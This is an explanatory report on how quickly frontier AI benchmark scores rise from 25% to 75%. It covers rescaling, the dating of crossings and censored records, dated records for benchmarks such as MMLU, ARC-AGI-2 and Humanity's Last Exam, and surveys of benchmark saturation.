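# How fast AI benchmarks go from 25% to 75%, and what the pace shows

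## Benchmark scores and the 25-to-75 time

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematical problems or bugs in real software that the system has to fix. Developers usually publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, and people often use several years of these scores as evidence of how fast AI is improving. One way to measure the pace is to count the months the best score takes to rise from 25% to 75%. A shorter time may mean that models are improving faster, but it may also mean that the test covers a narrower range of difficulty, that its scores are flawed, or that engineers have written better software around the models.

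### From single answers to a frontier score

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes a benchmark as test data plus a metric, adopted by a research community as a shared way to compare methods. The metric combines the successes and failures on individual outputs into one number. For example, a system that solves 310 of 500 tasks scores 62%.

A benchmark score depends on how many attempts a model gets at each task, because its answers vary from one run to the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on the first try, from pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k tries. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task on any given try would score 30% on pass@1 and 83% on pass@5.

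Many systems that carry out long tasks combine a model with a scaffold (also called a harness or wrapper), the software that gives the model tools and memory and handles retries and control flow. A system's benchmark score depends on both. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, rose from 42% to 95% after staff fixed the grading and used a less constrained scaffold.

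The frontier score is the best score any system had reached on a benchmark by a given date. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) calls the system that holds this score "state of the art", the field's usual phrase, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calls the running maximum the "frontier envelope". The frontier score cannot fall, because a weaker new model doesn't change the record. Different companies may hold the record at different times, so the score describes the field as a whole rather than any one developer.

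The 25-to-75 time is the calendar time between the dates on which the frontier score first reached 25% and 75%.

### Two other ways to time a benchmark

Many writers measure the time from a benchmark's release to its saturation, when top systems score near the ceiling and the test no longer separates them, but they define saturation differently. Krakauer treats scores above 90% as saturated. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) sets the threshold at 80% for any one model. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require the top models to be statistically indistinguishable and close to the best score observed, rather than above a fixed score, and build a saturation index on that basis. Since scores tend to climb slowly near the top, choosing 90% instead of 80% can make the saturation date much later.

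Other sources measure the time from a benchmark's release to human-level performance. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* sets the best baseline in a benchmark's own paper at −1 and human performance at 0, so each later result X falls at (X − human) / |baseline − human|. Our World in Data's widely seen chart, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, uses the same data on a scale that starts at −100. Contextual AI reports that systems caught up with humans within a year on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and even faster on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) gives a looser figure of eighteen months for SuperGLUE.

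How long AI takes to reach human level on a benchmark depends on which humans set the standard. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a four-option exam across many academic subjects. Unspecialised crowd workers scored 34.5% on it, and the paper estimates, partly by educated guess, that experts would score 89.8%. OpenAI's GPT-3 beat the crowd workers in the year the test came out, with 43.9%. Passing the expert estimate took about four years. OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8% in late 2024, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). Akhtar and colleagues point out that a test can remain useful after models pass human level, because it may still measure differences between them.

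Both measures start the clock on the day of publication, when the score depends partly on how the benchmark was designed. Some benchmark developers remove questions that the best models of the time can answer, so scores start low. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) notes this kind of filtering in HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam. The 25-to-75 time instead starts the clock at a score of 25% for every benchmark, but it leaves out the time taken to reach that score. If scores stay at 2% for three years and then rise sharply, the measure excludes those three years.

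### Why the middle of the range

Benchmark scores near 0% or 100% barely distinguish between systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, observes that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, while a very good model and an even better one both score 100%. Between these extremes, the score often follows a logistic curve as ability increases, rising slowly near 0%, fastest at 50% and slowly again near 100%. On such a curve, the gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 75% raises a score of 2% only to about 6%, and a score of 90% only to about 96%. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer and more complex work.

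The 25% and 75% thresholds are a convention. If ability grows steadily and the score follows a logistic curve, the climb from 10% to 90% takes exactly twice as long as the climb from 25% to 75%. Times measured between different thresholds are therefore not comparable, even when all the scores are accurate.

Scores on each benchmark stay in the informative range only briefly, so researchers have also built measures that remain useful for longer than any single benchmark. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single capability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take.

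### The measuring procedure

1. Fix the task set and the scoring rule. Only under constant test conditions can one credit a difference in scores to the systems themselves, as *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) explains. A revised task set counts as a new benchmark, and so does a switch from one attempt to five. Contamination, the presence of test tasks or answers in the data a model was trained on, can spoil the comparison even when the tasks stay the same.
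2. List the scores with the release dates of the models, and keep each score that beats all earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) calls the models that remain "SOTA on release". The date of the test run is a poor substitute, since evaluators often test a model long after its release.
3. Rescale the scores, so that 0% stands for guessing and 100% for the best attainable result.
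4. For each threshold, find the last record score below it and the first one at or above it.
5. State the uncertainty, both from the gaps between releases and from the limited number of tasks.

Rescaling needs two numbers. The guessing floor is the score that random answers would earn. The score ceiling is the highest score a correct system could get, which is below 100% if some tasks are faulty. The formula is:

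rescaled score = (raw score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Epoch AI applies the same formula to one of its test series and sets negative results to zero. When a system writes its own answer, the floor is usually close to 0%, so the formula changes scores little. On a four-option test, guessing gives a floor of 25%, so a raw score of 25% shows no ability. With a ceiling of 100%, the 25% threshold becomes a raw score of 43.75% (25 + 0.25 × 75), and the 75% threshold becomes 81.25% (25 + 0.75 × 75).

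The ceiling is harder to establish than the floor. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts MMLU's practical ceiling at about 93%, because around 6.5% of its questions contain errors. With that ceiling, the 25% and 75% thresholds correspond to raw scores of 42% and 76%. An analyst who assumed a ceiling of 100% would set the upper threshold five points higher and would tend to overstate the 25-to-75 time. If faulty tasks kept the highest attainable score on a test below 75%, and nobody corrected for them, models would never reach the upper threshold.

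### How exactly one can date a crossing

The record score on a benchmark rises only when somebody releases a better model, so it moves in steps and often jumps well past a threshold. The release date is exact, but it depends on the company's schedule as much as on the state of the technology. So we know only that the field became able to reach 25% sometime after the last record score below 25%, and no later than the first release that scored 25% or more.

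Consider an invented four-option test with a ceiling of 100% and six models:

| Release date | Model | Raw score | Rescaled score | Frontier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2024 | A | 34.0% | 12% | 12% |
| 1 May 2024 | B | 41.5% | 22% | 22% |
| 1 September 2024 | C | 64.0% | 52% | 52% |
| 1 February 2025 | D | 61.0% | 48% | 52% |
| 1 July 2025 | E | 70.0% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 November 2025 | F | 83.5% | 78% | 78% |

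Scores crossed 25% between models B and C, and 75% between models E and F. The rise therefore took at least ten months (1 September 2024 to 1 July 2025) and at most eighteen (1 May 2024 to 1 November 2025). Without rescaling, model A would already have scored above 25%, and the data would not show when the rise began.

A single figure depends on how analysts treat the days between releases. Epoch AI tries two options in its trend analyses: carrying the last top score forward until a model beats it, or drawing a straight line between top scores. For the invented record, the first method gives fourteen months, from model C to model F. The second gives about seventeen, because model C scored well above 25% while model F barely passed 75%. Both figures are guesses within the bounds. Epoch AI adds that the straight line keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

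The difference between the shortest and longest possible times always equals the sum of the two release gaps. Here each gap is four months, so the difference is eight months. That is tolerable for a three-year climb, but it is longer than a six-month climb itself. If a single release jumps from below 25% to above 75%, the shortest possible time is zero.

Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues start from the standard formula for the error of a score s on n tasks, √(s(1 − s)/n), though they reduce n in their own index so that a few very large tests don't dominate it. If the invented test has 400 questions, model F's raw score of 83.5% has a 95% margin of about 3.6 points, which reaches below the 81.25% threshold. Model B's margin reaches above the 43.75% threshold. Either crossing might therefore belong to a different release, so the range of ten to eighteen months is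 too narrow. With 10,000 questions, neither model's margin would reach its threshold.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate the delay between infection and first symptoms, because they often know when each event happened only to within a few days. In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) warn that taking the midpoint of each interval may bias the result. They recommend statistical methods that account for the full range of both intervals. The same advice applies to an average over many benchmarks.

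### Censored records

A score record is censored if one of the two crossings happened before measurement began or has not happened yet. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, which is 25.2% after rescaling, so the frontier had already passed the lower threshold when the benchmark appeared. Counting from the publication date would understate the 25-to-75 time. Testing older models afterwards can partly repair such a record. Lee gives a score of 32.4% before rescaling for GPT-2, from 2019, which places the crossing between GPT-2 and GPT-3, a gap of more than a year.

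As of April 2026, no model had scored 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU. The best score was 13.4% at its release in early 2025, and Lee put the leading model at 44.7% when he wrote. The time since a model first passed 25% was therefore only a lower bound on the benchmark's 25-to-75 time.

Averaging only the benchmarks that have reached 75% underestimates the average 25-to-75 time, because slow climbs are the most likely to be unfinished. Suppose ten benchmarks pass 25% on the same day, and five take 8 months to reach 75% while the other five take 30 months. The true average is 19 months, but an analyst who counts only the climbs finished after one year would get an average of 8 months. Dropping unfinished records also discards a lot of data. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* counted 27 benchmarks on which some model had reached 80% and 25 on which none had.

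Statisticians call this right truncation, and it can seriously bias an estimate. Charniga and colleagues cite an estimate of the mean incubation period of COVID-19 in early 2020 that was 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 days with one. The uncorrected figure would have supported a 10-day quarantine, but 14 days were needed to capture 99% of cases.

The bias can also make AI progress seem to be speeding up when it isn't. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* considers patients who fell ill with COVID-19 and died by 5 April 2020. Those who fell ill on 20 March could enter the sample only if they died in less than 16 days, and those who fell ill on 31 March only if they died in less than 5. The average time to death therefore looks shorter for the later group even if the disease has not changed. Similarly, a benchmark that passed 25% six months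 ago can count as finished only if it reached 75% within six months. A chart of finished benchmarks' times by starting year will thus tend to slope downwards in its last years even if progress has not accelerated. To avoid this, an analyst can record each unfinished benchmark as taking at least the number of months since it passed 25%, and use statistical methods designed for such data. Alternatively, the analyst can calculate the share of each year's benchmarks that reached 75% within a fixed period, such as twelve months, leaving out any that passed 25% less than twelve months ago.

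## Dated score records of single benchmarks, 2020 to 2026

On the main benchmarks of the early 2020s, the frontier score took roughly two to four years to rise from 25% to 75%. Among later benchmarks with a complete record, the slowest rise took less than two years and the fastest about three months. Several other later benchmarks have incomplete records because the score has not yet reached 75% or had already passed 25% when measurement began. Three of these rises have already lasted ten months or more.

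For each benchmark, the tables below give one record score below and one above each threshold. The months column gives the shortest and longest possible times from 25% to 75%, calculated from the dates of those scores and rounded to whole months. Unless otherwise noted, the model's developer or the benchmark's maintainers published the scores. Each score is dated to the month it was announced, even if the model came out later. Each row uses one setup as far as the available scores allow, which for the exams means a single answer without tools.

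### Four benchmarks from the early 2020s

MMLU has about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and GSM8K contains school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. In HumanEval, models write 164 short Python functions, which graders run against a set of tests. Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU and close to zero on the other three, so only MMLU scores are worth correcting for guessing.

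| Benchmark | Last below 25% | First past 25% | Last below 75% | First past 75% | Months (arithmetic) | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (rescaled) | GPT-2, Feb 2019 | GPT-3, May 2020 | Flan-PaLM, Oct 2022 | GPT-4, Mar 2023 | 29–49 | Complete |
| MATH | PaLM, 8.8%, Apr 2022 | Minerva, 33.6%, Jun 2022 | GPT-4 Turbo, 72.6%, Apr 2024 | GPT-4o, 76.6%, May 2024 | 21–25 | Complete |
| HumanEval | GPT-J, 11.6%, Jun 2021 | Codex, 28.8%, Jul 2021 | Claude 2, 71.2%, Jul 2023 | DeepSeek Coder, 79.3%, Nov 2023 | 24–29 | Complete |
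| GSM8K | None | Fine-tuned GPT-3, 33%, Oct 2021 | Minerva, 58.8%, Jun 2022 | GPT-4, 92%, Mar 2023 | At least 8 | Start censored |

MATH has the best-dated record of the four, because strong models happened to come out just before and just after the best score crossed 25% and 75%. That score was 6.9% when the benchmark appeared in March 2021, and it barely changed for a year. Then Google trained Minerva on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, and the score jumped past 25%.

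The published GSM8K scores don't show when models passed 25%, because OpenAI released the benchmark with a fine-tuned GPT-3 that already solved a third of the problems. The date they passed 75% depends on whether a model can answer each question many times and be scored on its most common answer. Minerva scored 78.5% this way, which would move the date from March 2023 to June 2022.

The date when HumanEval scores passed 75% also depends on the test setup. OpenAI reported 67% for GPT-4 in March 2023, while Microsoft researchers reported 82% that month after testing an early version of the same model. By their figure, a model had passed 75% eight months before DeepSeek Coder did.

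Exact dates read off a fitted curve could replace these ranges, but they would depend a good deal on the curve's shape, because each fit rests on only seven to ten record scores. Krakauer fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S) to the frontier score on each of these benchmarks and on GPQA Diamond, a harder science exam. He compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better fits. The logistic curve fit best for MMLU, but its AIC was only slightly lower than the straight line's, at 25.9 against 27.0. The straight line fit best for GSM8K and MATH. The Gompertz curve fit best for HumanEval, but it levelled off at 104%, above the maximum possible score.

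### MMLU with the guessing floor removed

MMLU has a floor of 25% and a ceiling of about 93%, so the 25% and 75% thresholds correspond to raw scores of 42% and 76%. The scores below for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 come from Lee, and the rescaled column is calculated from them.

| Date | Model | Raw score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 32.4% | 11% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | 28% |
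| December 2021 | Gopher | 60.0% | 51% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.5% | 63% |
| April 2022 | PaLM | 69.3% | 65% |
| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 75.2% | 74% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | 90% |

GPT-3 passed the lower threshold by two points, and would have barely passed it with a ceiling of 100%. The date would be the same even if GPT-3 had fallen short, because UnifiedQA, a question-answering model released the same month, scored 48.9%.

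There was then no notable new record for nineteen months, until DeepMind's Gopher reached 60.0%, about halfway between the floor and the ceiling. Three Google models followed within a year. The last of them, Flan-PaLM, scored just below the upper threshold, even though its score comes from a vote over several answers, a more generous setup than the others had. Five months later, GPT-4 scored well above the threshold.

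GPT-3 to Flan-PaLM took 29 months, and GPT-2 to GPT-4 took 49. Of the 20 extra months, 15 fall between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Measured by raw scores, the interval would have no starting point and would end at Flan-PaLM.

### The later benchmarks

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports on its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* page that people with doctorates in the subject score 65%, while skilled non-experts score 34% even with access to the web. In SWE-bench Verified, the system has to write working fixes for 500 problems reported in real software projects. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of coloured-grid puzzles in which the system infers a rule from a few worked examples and applies it to a new grid. Humanity's Last Exam covers expert-level questions in dozens of academic subjects. FrontierMath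 Tier 4 is the hardest level of a collection of research-grade mathematics problems.

OSWorld tests whether a system can operate a computer, using 369 tasks such as moving files or working across several applications. Computer science students complete about 72% of them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so the 75% threshold is slightly above the human baseline.

| Benchmark | Last below 25% | First past 25% | Last below 75% | First past 75% | Months (arithmetic) | Record |
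|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (rescaled) | GPT-4, Mar 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, Mar 2024 | o1, Sep 2024 | o3, Dec 2024 | 6–21 | Complete |
| ARC-AGI-1 (released models) | o1-preview, 18%, Sep 2024 | o1, about 32%, Dec 2024 | GPT-5 Pro, 70.2%, Oct 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 87.5%, Nov 2025 | 10–14 | Complete |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5 Pro, 18.3%, Oct 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview), 45.1%, Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 69.2%, Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (new version), 84.6%, Feb 2026 | 3–4 | Complete |
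| SWE-bench Verified | None | GPT-4o, 33.2%, Aug 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 71.4%, Sep 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.8%, Nov 2025 | At least 13 | Start censored |
| OSWorld | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22.0%, Oct 2024 | OpenAI's computer-using agent, 38.1%, Jan 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 66.3%, Nov 2025 | None by the end of 2025 | At least 10 | End open; tasks revised |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Grok 4, about 24%, Jul 2025 | GPT-5, about 26%, Aug 2025 | Claude Opus 5.5, 61.4%, Sep 2026 | None by October 2026 | At least 13 | End censored |
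| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% at launch, Jul 2025 | No date on one task set | No date on one task set | Claude Fable 5, 88%, Jun 2026 | At most 11 | Task set changed |

**GPQA Diamond.** With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, the 25% and 75% thresholds are raw scores of 43.75% and 81.25%. GPT-4 scored 35.7%, Claude 3 Opus 50.4% and o1 77.3%. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's o3 was the first model to beat the expert validators' score of 81.2%, reaching 87.7% in late 2024. The validators' score is almost equal to the 75% threshold.

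The crossing date also depends on the assumed ceiling. Krakauer's logistic curve for GPQA Diamond levels off at 92%. With that ceiling, the upper threshold would fall to about 75%, and o1 would have crossed it three months before o3. But Stanford HAI reports a best score of 93% for 2025, so a ceiling taken from a fitted curve is a weak reason to move the date.

**ARC-AGI-1.** OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. The choice between these dates makes little difference for GPQA Diamond, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% in March 2025. The choice matters much more for ARC-AGI-1, where a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% two weeks after the release of o1, which scored about 32%. If the preview counts, the time from 25% to 75% is at most three months and may be close to zero.

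The table leaves out the preview because OpenAI had trained it on part of the benchmark's public training tasks, and the version the company eventually released scored 53% at its medium setting. The table instead uses the frontier score among released models running without custom scaffolds, which first passed 75% with Gemini 3 in November 2025. A strict reading of "frontier score" would count the preview.

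**SWE-bench Verified.** This record starts above 25%, because GPT-4o had already solved 33.2% of the tasks when OpenAI published the set. For the 75% crossing, the table uses scores Stanford HAI reports for models running in the same deliberately simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% with Anthropic's own setup, which would move the crossing from November to September 2025. The launch score came from a third scaffold, so the first and last scores in this record are only roughly comparable.

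**OSWorld.** The maintainers repaired many of the tasks in July 2025 and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. The 2024 scores come from the old tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5's score comes from the repaired ones. Ten months is therefore a lower bound only if the repairs did not make the benchmark much harder.

### ARC-AGI-2 from 3.0% to 84.6%

The ARC Prize Foundation published the second version of its ARC-AGI benchmark in March 2025. It runs the models itself on private tasks and allows two attempts at each task. These conditions make this one of the more reliable score records available.

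In May 2025, the best general-purpose model in the foundation's report, o3, scored 3.0%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reached 8.6% the same month, and xAI's Grok 4 reached about 16% in July. GPT-5 Pro raised the record to 18.3% in October. More than six months after the launch, the record was still below 25%, so the 25-to-75 measure includes none of that time.

On 18 November Google announced Gemini 3. The standard model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 31.1%, and a mode called Deep Think, which uses far more computation on each task, scored 45.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro followed in December with 54.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.2% on 5 February 2026, and one week later an improved Deep Think scored 84.6%.

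The rise from 25% to 75% took at least 79 days, from 18 November to 5 February, and at most 129 days, from 6 October, when OpenAI opened GPT-5 Pro to developers, to 12 February. Excluding the expensive Deep Think mode makes little difference. Gemini 3 Pro still crosses 25% on 18 November, and Gemini 3.1 Pro crosses 75% on 19 February, with 77.1%, instead of 12 February.

Sampling error matters little for the same reason. The foundation's test has only 120 tasks, so Claude Opus 4.6's score of 69.2% has a 95% margin of error of about eight points, and its true score could be above the 75% threshold. In that case, the crossing would have come a week earlier.

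The record rose by about 3 percentage points a month between May and October 2025, and by about 16 a month, five times as fast, between October and February 2026. But a score near the bottom of a logistic curve rises slowly even when ability grows steadily. Converting each score p into its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), corrects for this, because log-odds rise in a straight line if the score follows a logistic curve over time. The log-odds rose from −3.5 to −1.5 in the first five months, or about 0.4 a month, and from −1.5 to 1.7 in the next four, or about 0.8 a month. On this scale progress roughly doubled in speed, and the rest of the apparent acceleration came from the score passing through the steep part of the curve.

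### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the only exam in the table whose top score was still clearly below 75% in autumn 2026. When the exam launched in January 2025, OpenAI's o1 led with 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. The record had risen to 38.3% by the end of that year, according to Stanford HAI's data. A version of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 48.4% in February 2026.

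The date Humanity's Last Exam passed 25% depends on whether a system may search the web. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's deep research had scored 26.6%, nearly three times the previous best. Deep research is an agent built on o3 that looks up and combines information for five to thirty minutes before it answers. Models without such tools didn't reach that level until the summer, when GPT-5 scored about 26%. By September 2026, the rise had lasted at least 19 months measured from deep research's score, or 13 months measured from GPT-5's.

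Both kinds of score are reported under the same name. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that many leaderboards leave out tool use, and that people often mix scores for the full exam with scores for the questions without images. The table therefore takes its latest figure from a single tester, Artificial Analysis, which uses only the text questions. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led its results with 61.4%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 59.1%.

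Refusals complicate even those runs, a problem the older exams did not have. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 9% of the questions when it set a record of 53% earlier in the year. Anthropic's safeguards block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that refuses 9% of the questions cannot score above 91%. Artificial Analysis marks its newer results as "Default Fallback", meaning that another Claude model answers when the first one refuses.

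The 13 months are a lower bound as of October. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), so the October figure should not be used as the year-end record.

### When the task set changes under the same name

SWE-bench is the clearest example of how combining scores from two task sets can mislead. The original benchmark came out in October 2023 with 2,294 tasks, and Claude 2 solved about 2% of them. In August 2024 OpenAI published the Verified subset, from which human reviewers had removed tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of that subset. A chart joining these two scores would show the field passing 25% within ten months.

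But GPT-4o with the same scaffold had solved only 16% of the original benchmark, so about half of its score on Verified came from the change of tasks. Because GPT-4o had not passed 25% on the original set and Claude 2 had never been tested on Verified, neither set has a recorded crossing of 25% between those two dates.

Humanity's Last Exam changed less at first. Fortune described a test of over 3,000 questions. Scale AI, which helped build the exam, records on its leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, that the makers settled on 2,500 questions in April 2025. They dropped questions that outside reviewers had shown to be wrong. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. Models scored about the same before and after, but Scale AI moved the old results to a separate list. Artificial Analysis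 later made a larger change. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the full exam among its legacy tests and uses a selection named HLE-Diamond in its main index. A score of 75% on HLE-Diamond would not complete the record in the table.

FrontierMath Tier 4 was revised midway through its rise. Epoch AI estimates that 40% of the Tier 4 problems in the first version were faulty. With a ceiling of 60%, the 25% and 75% thresholds on that version would be raw scores of 15% and 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31.3% at the end of 2025, which is just above 25% as a raw score but rescales to 52%.

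Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, both in Epoch AI's standard scaffold, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. With so few problems, a 75% score has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 had crossed the threshold. The Decoder compares Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored below 10% in early 2026. This comparison reflects only Anthropic's progress, because OpenAI had already reached a much higher score by then.

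The rise from 25% to 75% took at most eleven months. A score of about 5% at the launch in July 2025 would be far below 25% on any reasonable correction, and the score had passed 75% by June 2026, when it was 88%. Because of the break in the record, the rise can't be dated more precisely.

ARC-AGI-3 needs a separate record from ARC-AGI-2 because both the task and the scoring are different. It replaces the static puzzles of the first two versions with interactive games whose rules the system has to learn by playing, and it scores how efficiently the system plays.

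Even when the tasks stay the same, rescaling can also make scores look comparable when they are not. Stanford HAI states that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from around 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025, but those are percentages of a human baseline. The same report's chart of raw scores, all from the common scaffold, shows Claude Opus 4.5 leading with 76.8% in February 2026. Reading the first two figures as raw scores would wrongly suggest that models could solve nearly all the tasks by 2025.

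### Comparing the two periods

The three complete early records average 25 months using the shortest times and 34 using the longest. The three complete later records average between 6 and 13 months. On these six benchmarks, the frontier score rose somewhere between two and five times as fast in the later period. The lower estimate compares the shortest early times with the longest later ones.

Adding the unfinished and partly hidden records weakens this result considerably. SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam each took at least 13 months, and OSWorld took at least 10. Including them raises the later average to at least 9 months, and the records set no upper limit. Humanity's Last Exam gained about 35 points in the 13 months after GPT-5. At that pace, it would take roughly 19 months to go from 25% to 75%, close to the 21 months that MATH may have taken.

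Pairing similar tests gives a more useful comparison than an average, because MMLU and ARC-AGI-2 have almost nothing in common.

| Kind of test | Earlier benchmark | Months | Later benchmark | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-option exam | MMLU | 29–49 | GPQA Diamond | 6–21 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 21–25 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | At most 11 |
| Programming | HumanEval | 24–29 | SWE-bench Verified | At least 13 |
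| Grid puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | 10–14 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3–4 |

The frontier score rose faster on the later exam, mathematics test and puzzle set than on the earlier ones. Both puzzle sets belong to the later period, so that pair shows a speed-up within that period. For programming, it is unclear whether the score rose faster on the later benchmark, because the true figure for SWE-bench Verified could be higher or lower than HumanEval's.

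These benchmarks also differ in how much the difficulty of their questions varies. MMLU mixes school-level and professional-level questions, so a model can gain points over a wide range of ability. The ARC Prize Foundation chose ARC-AGI-2 tasks of similar difficulty, so a model that can solve some of them is likely to solve many. At the same rate of improvement, models go from 25% to 75% faster on a test with a narrower range of difficulty. We can't tell from the dates alone how much of the gap this explains.

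The choice of benchmarks can make the later period look faster or slower. Stanford HAI tracks two other agent benchmarks that would make it look faster. On GAIA, a set of everyday research questions for AI assistants, the best score rose from about 20% in January 2025 to 74.5% that September, half a point short of 75%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the best score rose from 20% in February 2025 to 77.3% about a year later.

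The same report also contains tests that suggest a slower pace. On TaxEval, a set of over 1,500 tax questions, the fifteen best models in early 2026 all scored between 74% and 77%. One of them was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so newer models had improved on it by less than three points in over a year. Robots succeeded in only 12% of real household tasks, still below the 25% starting point. Lists of well-known benchmarks tend to leave such cases out, since developers have little to announce when scores hardly move.

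The boundary between the periods is also imprecise. The frontier score on MATH passed 75% in May 2024, two months after the score on GPQA Diamond passed 25%. Sorting the records by the year they ended would move MATH into the later group and raise that group's average. The individual records better support a narrower claim. By 2025, frontier scores on a new, difficult benchmark could rise from 25% to 75% in a few months, whereas in every complete record from the early 2020s that rise took at least 21 months.

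## Surveys of many benchmarks

Nobody appears to have published 25-to-75 times for a large collection of benchmarks. Existing surveys measure other things, such as the shape of each score curve, the time AI systems took to match people, or how close together the top scores are. They support the view that popular benchmarks now saturate within a few years, and sometimes within months, while some older ones lasted longer. It is harder to show that benchmarks have saturated faster and faster during the 2020s, because the surveys cover an unrepresentative set of benchmarks and most of the surveys record no durations.

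### A thousand score curves sorted by shape

The largest survey is *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022). It covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, with scores from 2008 to mid-2021 taken from Papers With Code, a public repository of benchmark results. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates, so nearly half cannot be used to measure the speed of progress.

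To compare the curves, they kept only those with at least five record scores spread over at least a year. That left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, because some benchmarks use several metrics. They sorted the curves with a self-organising map, a neural network that places similar curves near each other, and found three clusters.

| Shape of the curve | Number of curves | Share | Benchmark that illustrates the shape |
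|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet (labelling photographs) |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% | UCF101 (recognising actions in videos) |
| Long plateau, then a burst | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS (classifying proteins) |

These clusters don't show how fast scores rose. Before sorting the curves, Ott and colleagues rescaled each one to run from 0 at its lowest score to 1 at its highest, and put them all on a common time axis. A benchmark that rose from 88% to 90% in one year could therefore end up in the same cluster as one that rose from 10% to 90% in eight years.

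The plateaus are ambiguous for the same reason. A plateau may mean that the technology stopped improving, that researchers lost interest in the benchmark, or that scores reached the ceiling. After rescaling, a curve that stalled at 40% looks the same as one that stalled at 99%.

Papers With Code is also incomplete. To estimate how much it misses, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random, found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them, and read a random sample of 365. Fourteen of these reported a new record, which implies about 291 record-setting papers in total. Papers With Code had 95, or about a third. Because the estimate is based on only fourteen papers, the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to more than half. Missing records can make a benchmark appear to cross a threshold later than it did, and can make steady progress look sudden.

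Some of the bursts are nonetheless real, and Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on benchmarks is hard to predict. Later language models have produced similar jumps. Stanford HAI's *technical performance* chapter for 2025 reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. OpenAI released both models in 2024, so almost the whole climb from 25% to 75% took place within one year.

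### Time to human level

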